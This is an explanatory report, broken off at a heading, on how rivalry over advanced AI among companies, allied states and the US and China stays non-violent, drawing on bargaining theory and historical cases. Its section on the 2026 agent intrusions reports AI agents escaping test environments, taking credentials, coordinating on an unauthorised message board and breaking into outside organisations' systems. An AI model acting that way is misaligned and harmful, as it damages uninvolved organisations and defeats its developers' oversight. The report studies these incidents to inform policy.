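# How competition over advanced AI stays non-violent between companies, allied states and rival blocs

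## What escalation means and why rivals usually settle

Frontier AI developers are the companies and state projects that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence of their time. They compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. Governments compete too, because they expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military strength. So far most of this competition looks like ordinary commercial and diplomatic rivalry. Some writers on security fear that it could turn violent, especially if one side came close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Political scientists and economists have long studied why some rivals fight while others settle, and much of their theory applies to competition over AI.

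### A ladder of harm

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote the study for the US Air Force after a 2004 war game in which escalation got out of control, to the surprise of everyone involved. Because the threshold depends on the participants' judgement, one side can cross it without meaning to. The Cold War strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder, and five rungs are enough to describe it between rivals in AI.

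| Rung | What it could look like in AI |
|---|---|
| Legal and economic pressure | A developer sues a competitor over trade secrets; a government bars the sale of advanced chips to another country's developers |
| Espionage | Spies copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned |
| Covert sabotage | Intruders corrupt training data or damage a cooling system, and their government denies it |
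| Open attack on a data centre | A state destroys the building with missiles or drones and does not hide its part |
| War | Armed forces fight each other over more than a single target |

The lower rungs fall under what a later RAND report, on Russia, China and Iran, calls measures short of war. Some conduct doesn't fit neatly on any one rung, such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, disclosed in February 2026 that Chinese developers had drawn about 16 million exchanges from its systems, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts a later campaign by Alibaba at 151 million. A Chinese developer may regard this as sharp commercial practice, but if the American side regards it as theft, that is enough to make it escalation under RAND's definition.

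Rivals often stop short of violence. *Back to the Brink*, from the Dutch think tank HCSS, counts more than 450 international crises since the end of the First World War, 45% of them without any violence. The figure probably understates how often states settle, since it leaves out disputes that diplomats resolve before they become crises.

### The rivals

Three pairs of rivals recur throughout this report. Anthropic and OpenAI represent companies in one country. They are subject to the same government, and neither has an army. The United States and Britain represent states in one bloc, which is a group of states that share an alliance or a durable alignment, usually around one leading power. The United States and China represent rival blocs. They have no alliance and no common authority, and both have nuclear weapons.

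American companies led the field in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on the independent Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, passing Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on a separate capabilities index from the research institute Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The margin between the American companies is thin. Before those releases, OpenAI's best model had 166 points on the Epoch AI index and Anthropic's had 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on that index rises by 14 points a year, so a two-point lead is less than two months of progress.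 China is further behind. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, which leaves America's allies behind as well, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range from four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a gap of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, instead emphasizes China's breadth, with dozens of strong developers competing against three leading American companies.

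### Fearon's puzzle

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that wars recur even though both sides know in advance that fighting will destroy lives and wealth. They could agree beforehand to whatever terms a war would end on and keep what it would have destroyed. Fearon argues that neither the lack of a world government nor each side's expectation of gaining more than it would lose explains a war, because neither shows why the two sides missed a deal that both would have preferred.

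Fearon's model makes the point precise. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of size 1 that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A suffers losses worth a from the fighting, and B suffers losses worth b. War is then worth p − a to A, on average, and A prefers any share larger than that. War is worth 1 − p − b to B. If A takes a share x, B keeps 1 − x, and B prefers this to war as long as x is smaller than p + b. So both sides prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

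Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war (p = 0.5) and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting (a = b = 0.1). War is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize, including an even split. If A is much stronger, with p = 0.8 and the same losses from fighting, the range shifts to between 0.7 and 0.9. B gives up most of the prize but still does better than it would in a war it would probably lose.

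The costs in this model are relative to the value of the prize, so the same physical destruction would weigh less if leaders came to believe that first place in AI was worth almost any sacrifice. With a = b = 0.02, the range shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.52. A settlement still exists, but the rivals can miss it through a small misjudgement.

Fearon has to assume that there is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently; that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and that the sides can divide the prize finely. He also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so his model leaves out leaders who gain from a war while their citizens suffer the losses. He thinks such cases are very important in practice.

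### Private information

Fearon argues that two obstacles keep rational rivals from reaching a bargain that would suit both. One is private information, which is what a side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Suppose each side's costs are 0.1, as before, and each puts its own chance of winning at 0.7. A then demands at least 0.6, but B will leave A at most 0.4, so no deal is acceptable to both. In general, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1 + a + b.

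Rivals can't simply compare what they know, because each gets better terms by looking stronger than it is. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, repeats the story that the Soviet Union flew the same fighter planes over a parade more than once so that foreign observers would overcount them. A state facing an opponent that may be bluffing has to gamble on how much to offer. The more it offers, the more likely the other side is to accept, but the less it keeps. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the best offer usually carries some risk of war.

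Whether bargaining can guarantee peace depends on what each side is hiding. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish hidden preferences, such as how much a state minds the losses from fighting, from hidden strength. If both sides know the balance of power and only preferences are secret, a mediator can propose shares in proportion to strength, and both will accept. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong state must receive more than a weak one, so a weak state will pretend to be strong unless the larger share comes with a real risk of war.

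AI belongs largely to this harder case. Satellite images and public records give a fair idea of a rival's data-centre capacity, as Delaney observes, but they do not show which algorithms run there or what the resulting models can do. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose estimates ChinaTalk reports, estimates that the leading US developers have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese rivals, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation closes about half of that gap, so an observer who judged the Chinese models by computing power alone would place them about half a year too far behind. Release dates, by contrast, understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to account for this.

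Rivals can disagree even about the published numbers. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Epoch AI's figure of seven months looks different partly because it uses different units. Seven months of progress on Epoch's index is about eight points, or 5% of a score of 166. Perceptions also differ. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and none had a clear answer. A lead on benchmarks is also not the same as p, since it is unknown how much a better model would add to a country's chance of winning a war. The two governments may hold quite different secret evidence on that question.

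Delaney favours more openness as a remedy, but warns that a government might learn something about its rival that frightens it. There is some historical support for this concern. Powell argues that Britain grew more willing to fight in the 1930s as it learned what Hitler wanted, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Powell also doubts that ignorance can explain long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's strength well.

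### Broken promises and prizes that nobody can split

The other obstacle is the commitment problem. Both sides prefer a settlement to war, but one refuses it because the other will later be able and tempted to break it. Concessions can create this problem. Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to return. Conceding computing power carries a similar risk, because a state that gives its rival chips to settle one dispute may face a stronger rival in the next.

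Superintelligence would raise the problem in an extreme form. Delaney argues that the first country to build it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others lastingly. Nobody could then punish that country for breaking its earlier promises, so its rivals have little reason to rely on them beforehand. Delaney thinks it more likely than not that a country which built superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. One reader put the probability below 10%, arguing that even very capable AI would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal reliably. Another expected governments to see the change as something like the gradual spread of computers through their armed forces. This objection would matter even if Delaney were right about the technology, because leaders act on the shift in power that they expect.

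Fearon accepts in principle that a prize nobody can divide could be a third obstacle to settlement, but he gives it less weight because states can nearly always find something to trade. They can pay each other, link one dispute to another, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, seem to have shared out construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars among themselves. When France and Prussia fell out over who should take the Spanish throne, the candidates could in theory have alternated, but convention and domestic politics ruled this out. Powell goes further, arguing that even when the prize is indivisible, both sides would prefer a lottery weighted by their strength to a war with the same odds, because the lottery avoids the damage of fighting. But the loser may refuse to honour the draw, so indivisibility is a commitment problem too.

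Being first to superintelligence is perhaps the closest thing in AI to a prize that rivals cannot divide, though the winner could still share its income and access to its systems. It is less clear whether the others could trust it to keep sharing. Letting software negotiate would not remove these difficulties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetries and commitment problems among seven risk factors for systems of interacting AI agents.

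### With and without an enforcer

In a well-ordered state, the government can punish whoever uses force. In Fearon's model, this greatly increases a and b. At p = 0.5 and a = b = 0.5, the bargaining range stretches from 0 to 1, so any division is at least as good as violence for both sides. However hard Anthropic and OpenAI compete, then, neither gains from attacking the other's data centres. The government also makes promises binding, for companies mainly through the courts, which removes much of the commitment problem. It does less about private information. Baliga and Sjöström show that hidden strength can prevent a bargain even where the parties can sign an enforceable treaty, so companies will go on misjudging each other and losing money as a result.

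No such authority stands above the United States and Britain, or above the United States and China. Scholars and strategists have proposed several substitutes. Nuclear retaliation would make a major attack ruinous even for the stronger side. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a newer proposal, states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. A leading state could promise not to threaten its rivals' survival even if AI would let it, and could also let them inspect enough of its AI development to believe the promise. International organisations, agreements and crisis channels could settle terms in advance and help leaders correct a misreading before they act on it. Democracies rarely or never go to war with each other, and one explanation is that their public politics makes promises and threats easier to believe. A shared external threat gives the members of a bloc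 a reason to limit their own quarrels, since each may need the others' help. Trade, including trade in chips, makes war more damaging to both sides, because each would lose goods it cannot quickly replace.

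## Rival AI companies under a common legal order

Nolan (2026) calls OpenAI the bitter rival of Anthropic, yet neither company has used force against the other. In Fearon's model, this is because they share a government that makes violence ruinous and promises enforceable. Their peace is only weak evidence for the model, because large companies in rich countries hardly ever use force against each other. Cases where companies did fight are better evidence of which parts of a legal order keep the peace.

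### Why AI companies go to court

The state makes violence between rival AI companies riskier and less rewarding. Suppose the executives of one developer believed that a competitor's new model would ruin them, and considered wrecking the data centre that runs it. They would have to recruit people for a serious crime in a country where the police and the army have far more force than any private employer, and they could go to prison themselves. They would also be unlikely to keep any advantage they gained, since the competitor could sue for its losses and rent computers elsewhere.

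Courts also let rivals depend on each other. Google builds the Gemini models and designs its own AI chips, and it has struck deals to share those chips with Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026). Without an enforceable contract, Anthropic would have to worry that Google might withdraw its computing power just before an important release. A lawsuit can also uncover some private information, because American courts can make each side hand over internal documents.

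Investors and customers also put some pressure on AI companies to obey the law. Anthropic and OpenAI need outside money to pay for computing power, and the US government can exclude lawbreakers from its contracts. But this works only if investors and customers care. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company, and NPR (2026) noted that Meta's chief executive announced a preview of a new coding agent the same day.

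With force ruled out, AI companies can still hurt each other by hiring away staff. In July 2025 Meta hired three researchers from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as part of what The Information described as an unprecedented recruiting push. California, where many of these companies have their headquarters, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a company that loses staff this way usually has little to sue over unless they take confidential files with them. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied.

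Companies also refuse to serve each other. In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service, but it offered to keep access open for safety testing. The Information reports that Amazon has changed its website's code to keep out Google's AI agents. A company that is refused service can retaliate in the same way or go to court, and either would harm it less than resorting to violence.

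### Companies that did fight

In 1878 two American railway companies, the Denver and Rio Grande and the Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe, sent construction crews to the Royal Gorge, a canyon that in places had room for only one track beside the river. It was the best route to the silver that prospectors had found around Leadville, high in the Colorado mountains. Each company went to court and armed its men, and the Rio Grande's crews built stone forts to block the Santa Fe's.

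In April 1879 the US Supreme Court upheld the Rio Grande's prior right to the gorge. By then the Santa Fe was running the Rio Grande's existing railway under a lease that the Rio Grande wanted to end, and state and federal judges issued conflicting orders. That June the Rio Grande's men, acting on a state judge's order, seized stations along the line. The Santa Fe had brought in gunmen under Bat Masterson, a Dodge City lawman, to hold the railway's buildings at Pueblo. Only a few people died. The companies settled in 1880, when the Rio Grande agreed to pay $1.8 million for the Santa Fe's work in the gorge and each company promised to stay out of some of the other's territory.

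The settlement divided a prize that had looked indivisible, much as Fearon would expect. Reaching it took two years, partly because each company could find a judge whose order gave its armed men a legal excuse. Possession also mattered, because a company that already had track in the gorge would be hard to remove, whatever the courts later decided.

The Dutch and English East India companies had far more freedom to fight. The Dutch company's 1602 charter let it build forts, hire soldiers and make treaties in Asia. Both companies wanted the cloves and nutmeg of the Moluccas, islands in present-day Indonesia. In 1619, under pressure from their governments, they agreed that the English would get a third of the spice trade there. Four years later the Dutch governor on the island of Amboyna accused English traders of plotting with Japanese mercenaries to take his fort. Dutch officials tortured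 the suspects until they confessed, then beheaded ten Englishmen, nine Japanese and a Portuguese. Historians still disagree about whether there was a plot.

The Dutch held a trial, but the English company denied that the court had any right to judge its employees, and no higher court had authority over both companies. News took months to reach Europe. The two governments took up the dispute, and the English company received compensation only after the first Anglo-Dutch war, under the peace treaty of 1654. Trade was one of several causes of that war, and Amboyna remained a grievance in England for decades.

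Illegal markets provide more systematic evidence, because researchers can compare many places before and after a change. In *The Use of Violence in Illegal Markets*, Chimeli and Soares (2017) found that after Brazil restricted and eventually banned mahogany logging, murders rose in areas where mahogany grew, compared with other areas. One likely reason is that people who kept trading the wood could no longer take their disputes to court.

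An illegal market can stay peaceful, however, if traffickers expect lasting protection, even from corrupt officials. *Does Illegality Breed Violence?* (Snyder and Durán-Martínez, 2009) argues that such officials can keep a drug market quiet by selling protection to traffickers, and that violence grew in Mexico when those arrangements broke down. *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (Dell, 2015) compares towns where the party behind the government's crackdown on drugs narrowly won the race for mayor with towns where it narrowly lost. Drug-related killings rose after the narrow wins, and Dell's evidence suggests that rivals were trying to displace traffickers whom the police had weakened.

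| Case | What the rivals wanted | Who could enforce a settlement | Who could fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Gorge | A canyon with room for one track | Courts whose orders conflicted | Construction crews and hired gunmen |
| East India companies | Control of the spice trade | Two governments, months away by sea | Company soldiers |
| Illegal drug markets | Routes and territory | Corrupt officials, at best | Armed traffickers |
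| American AI developers in 2026 | Customers, researchers and the technical lead | Courts and the federal government | Nobody on the payroll |

In each violent case, one side could seize and hold something valuable, the rivals doubted that any authority would reverse the result, and they had armed men at hand. American AI developers differ most clearly on the last two points. The Royal Gorge case shows that rivals can doubt enforcement even in a country with working courts, because the courts disagree or act too late. A developer that thought its competitor was weeks away from superintelligence would not be much reassured by a lawsuit that might take years. It could ask a judge for an emergency order, but the judge would have to understand the danger and be able to check that the competitor obeyed.

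### The agent intrusions of 2026

A company that wants to break into a competitor's computers no longer needs many people, because AI agents (models that can carry out long series of actions on a computer) can do much of the work. In 2026, agents from four American developers entered other organisations' systems. All four developers say that this happened during tests of their models' hacking skills and that nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

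The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a New York company whose platform hosts AI models and data sets. In July, OpenAI's agents entered its production systems and obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. According to Mondaq, it told law enforcement before anyone knew that OpenAI was the source, and made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI traced the activity to its own models on 20 July, notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part the next day.

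Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents had done and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for research on defences (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). Hugging Face had used an open Chinese model to analyse the attack after commercial AI tools refused because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme that supplies OpenAI's models to security teams. OpenAI (2026) published a statement from Delangue thanking it for the collaboration.

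OpenAI also let outsiders investigate at its offices for six days, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to Greenblatt, they found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt also says that METR took no payment. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to the agents' behaviour, mostly during a single week, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own inquiry. The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, doubts that the public has heard the full story. However, OpenAI's own report admitted some embarrassing facts. Axios,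 in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. At one company, they reached several hundred rows of production data. At another, a security company, a model took the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs, and contacted the three organisations four days later. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing. Anthropic also began talks with METR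 about an independent review.

Meta and Google told the public much less. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered a company and changed its internal systems. Meta confirmed the intrusion but would not give NPR details of what the model had done. Google's Gemini entered three companies in May. According to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, Google confirmed this only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and said that it had notified the authorities. Google also said that the three companies knew, and that Gemini had stopped in each case before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to tell the public because its safety checks had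 worked. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside testing company, Irregular, whose test environments were unintentionally connected to the internet.

OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused its riskier training for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the start of September.

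In response, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta calling for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose such incidents. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who backs a bill for independent oversight of AI, complained to the Indian Express that reporting was still voluntary. According to a lawsuit covered in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do. OpenAI calls the suit meritless.

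### Why nobody hit back

None of the organisations is known to have retaliated by attacking a developer's systems, probably because nobody had meant to harm them. Intent also matters in law, since the main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires it. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats it as an open question whether a company could be liable when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the Act would ordinarily prohibit the same conduct by a human.

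Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why prosecutors haven't charged OpenAI, and compares the case to the Morris worm, which disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Robert Morris, the graduate student who released it, said he had not meant to cause damage. A court convicted him anyway, and an appeals court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he had meant to gain access without permission. OpenAI's staff did not mean their agents to enter Hugging Face, which is probably the important difference, but they did choose to run the test with weaker safeguards. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, told The Korea Times (*What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models*, 2026) that this was a human decision and that talk of a rogue AI takes some of the blame off the company.

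Schneier also offers a thought experiment that suggests intent is not the whole explanation. He writes that if the model had come from a Chinese company, there would have been an international crisis. The accident would have been just as unintended, but Americans would have been less likely to believe it was one, and they would have had different options if they didn't. Hugging Face had good reason to believe OpenAI, which came forward within a day of finding the connection and opened some of its records to outsiders. If Hugging Face had come to doubt OpenAI's account, it could still have gone to court.

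Weakness and self-interest also played a part. Delangue told CNN that a company of about 200 people had neither the means nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian account of the interview. Retaliating with its own agents would have been a deliberate crime, since American law has no general exception for victims who hack back. None of the named victims was competing to build the strongest model, so the incidents are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if Anthropic's agents copied its model weights. OpenAI would probably sue, and that dispute would be harder to settle with apologies and computing power, because OpenAI could not take back what its competitor had learned.

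Courts will have to be careful about how much they excuse. If a developer escaped all responsibility whenever its agents acted without orders, it would have less reason to contain them, and a dishonest company could pass off a deliberate intrusion as an accident. Outside investigations help because first accounts can be too favourable to the developer. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to operational failures. It later acknowledged misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended, of a severity its pre-release checks had not revealed. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review the inquiry into every serious incident, with access to the models and their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

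### Attempts to slow down together

The intrusions led some executives to argue that the whole industry should slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, and Musk also backed Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump had rejected limits on AI development that month, saying he worried more about losing America's lead over China, ETV Bharat reports.

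Developers that want to slow down may still race, as a simple model shows. Suppose that in each period two developers gain 3 apiece if both slow down and 1 apiece if both race. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single period, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the game continues indefinitely, each can threaten to race forever after a breach. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the value a developer places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − d) and breaking it is worth 5 + d/(1 − d), so a developer does at least as well by keeping it if d is at least 0.5. If the other side needs two periods to notice a breach, d must be at least 0.71. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten that delay.

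The model assumes there will always be another period in which to punish a cheater, so it fails if a single breach could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Competition law makes it hard for AI companies to formally agree to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between Anthropic and OpenAI to delay their next models could look like a cartel, since customers would wait longer and might pay more. A safety motive may not make such a pact legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, because the society was in effect arguing that competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department sued carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the case was settled. An agreement to delay AI for safety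 would have a better motive, but it would still be an agreement among competitors about how fast to improve their products.

Companies have options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, and they can generally lobby together for binding rules or cooperate on safety research. Exchanging detailed plans for future models is riskier, although a developer might want that information before trusting a competitor to slow down. Congress could remove much of the legal doubt by exempting safety agreements that a regulator approves and supervises.

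On 29 September, Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies pledged to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the pledge in court. If the auditors are independent and publish what they find, they might still make each company's conduct easier for the others to see. But the accord does not commit the companies to a common pace, so they could comply fully and still race much as they do now.

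### When the rivals share no court

A dispute between an American and a British developer would still be mostly legal. The two countries have an extradition treaty, and companies on both sides can sign contracts that send disputes to arbitration. Courts in either country will usually enforce the resulting awards. One of the 2026 incidents involved both countries. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute published the incident, and Anthropic began an in-depth analysis.

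The law offers much less help in disputes between American and Chinese companies. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and the five Chinese military officers it charged with hacking American companies in 2014 never stood trial. An American developer that accuses a Chinese one of theft can block its accounts, but it has to ask the US government for anything stronger, which turns the dispute into one between governments. The crisis channel that the two countries announced in September could help them exchange explanations, but it cannot compel either side to produce evidence.

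Government control of a developer would have a similar effect. So far the US government has sought oversight rather than control. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give it new models for security testing before release, then removed the details from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). A takeover would probably need the support of Congress. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority.

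A government that ran its country's leading AI developers could stop the race among them and make one promise to a foreign rival on behalf of all. State control would also bring the armed forces and intelligence services into a commercial rivalry. A developer's data centres would look more like military targets, and foreigners it harmed would find it harder to sue, because states enjoy broad immunity in each other's courts. Under international law, a state is responsible for the acts of its agencies and of those who act under its direction or control. If AI agents from a state-run American developer broke into a Chinese laboratory during a test, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe Washington's assurance that nobody had ordered it.

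## Sudden shifts in power and preventive attack

Even if Beijing believed Washington's account of such an intrusion, and each government knew exactly how strong the other was, the two could still go to war over AI. Powell shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even when neither state has private information that would prevent a settlement. Political scientists call an attack preventive when the attacker strikes because it expects to be weaker later. Many historians count Germany in 1914 as an example, since its generals expected Russia's army and railways to outgrow Germany's within a few years. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered.

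### When waiting is worse than fighting

The obstacle is the commitment problem. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, a rising state's promise not to exploit its rival is worthless once it dominates. A simple version of Powell's model shows when this leads to an attack. Two states share a prize of size 1 that yields benefits in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later, and either war would cost it c. Let d again be the weight it gives the future, so that the present period counts for 1 − d and everything afterwards for d. Attacking now is worth p1 − c. If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it today is the whole prize for one period, worth 1 − d. After that, the rival has to leave it only what it could get by fighting, which is p2 − c, or nothing if a war would cost more than it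 could win. The declining state therefore attacks if

p1 − c > (1 − d) + d × max(p2 − c, 0).

The numbers below are purely illustrative and set d at 0.9.

| Case | p1 | p2 | c | Value of attacking now | Most it can get by waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fall | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| Large fall | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Attack |
| Large fall, costly war | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.10 | Peace |

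In the second case, both sides would gain from a deal that gave the declining state half the prize for ever. The declining state attacks because the rising state would later have no reason to keep to the deal.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of victory fell from 0.50 to 0.10 in eight steps of 0.05, one in each period, it would never attack, even with c at 0.1, because before each step the rising state could offer it enough of the prize to make up for the next small loss. But in the first period the rising state would have to offer 85% of the prize, which its leaders might find hard to justify at home when they expected to be much stronger soon.

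This version is harsher than Powell's because it lets the rising state dictate the later terms. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps what a war would have destroyed. If both states are patient, they fight when the fall in the declining state's chance of victory, multiplied by the share of the prize that would survive a war, exceeds the share that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, that chance would have to fall by more than 25 percentage points. An attack would therefore be less likely if the rising state could find a way to commit itself to generous terms.

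Powell also looks at disputes over things that are themselves a source of power, such as a mountain pass. Drawing on Fearon's work, he shows that a state may give up territory bit by bit without fighting if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. A concession that makes the odds jump can lead to war, and between very patient states even a small jump may be enough. Computer chips resemble such territory. Selling a rival slightly more of them would normally shift power only a little, but the shift would be larger if the extra chips let the rival train a model that could automate AI research.

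### Why an AI race might bring such a shift

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build such systems also gives America's rivals a reason to attack. Supporters of a US race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their survival first. If China's leaders believed the same, they would see an American project as a threat to China's survival.

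Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage could be decisive only if it arrived very quickly and overcame nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or interfere in time. A rival that expected a sudden leap would have to act before the project succeeded, because it could no longer resist afterwards. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even a few small nuclear weapons, hoping that the war would stay limited. This would be a terrible gamble, but they argue that a rational government might take it if it thought the alternative was permanent subjection.

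Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions. The rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might expect to win the race themselves. They consider secrecy unlikely because of the resources such a project would need. The last exception could apply to China, which is months rather than years behind, but only if its leaders believed they could close the gap before it became decisive.

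In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt shares Delaney's worry that nobody could punish a state that got far enough ahead, and concludes that a state that was behind might see no better option than to start a war before that happened. He thinks AI would probably create enough wealth to divide in a way that everyone preferred to war, but events might move too fast for leaders to find such a division. He also warns that a leading state might attack a weaker one to keep it from building destructive technology.

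Preventive attack is now part of the American policy debate. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged US agencies to begin working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. A South China Morning Post report quoted in the blog post *Look who wants to start another war!* lists espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres among these measures. Stokes wanted the agencies to identify possible targets and weapons, and to weigh the risk of a general war. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), leaves out most of these conditions and says the proposal was widely criticised as reckless. Stokes was asking for contingency planning, but Chinese officials who read about it could reasonably conclude that some Americans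 take the option of attacking seriously.

### Why governments might hold back

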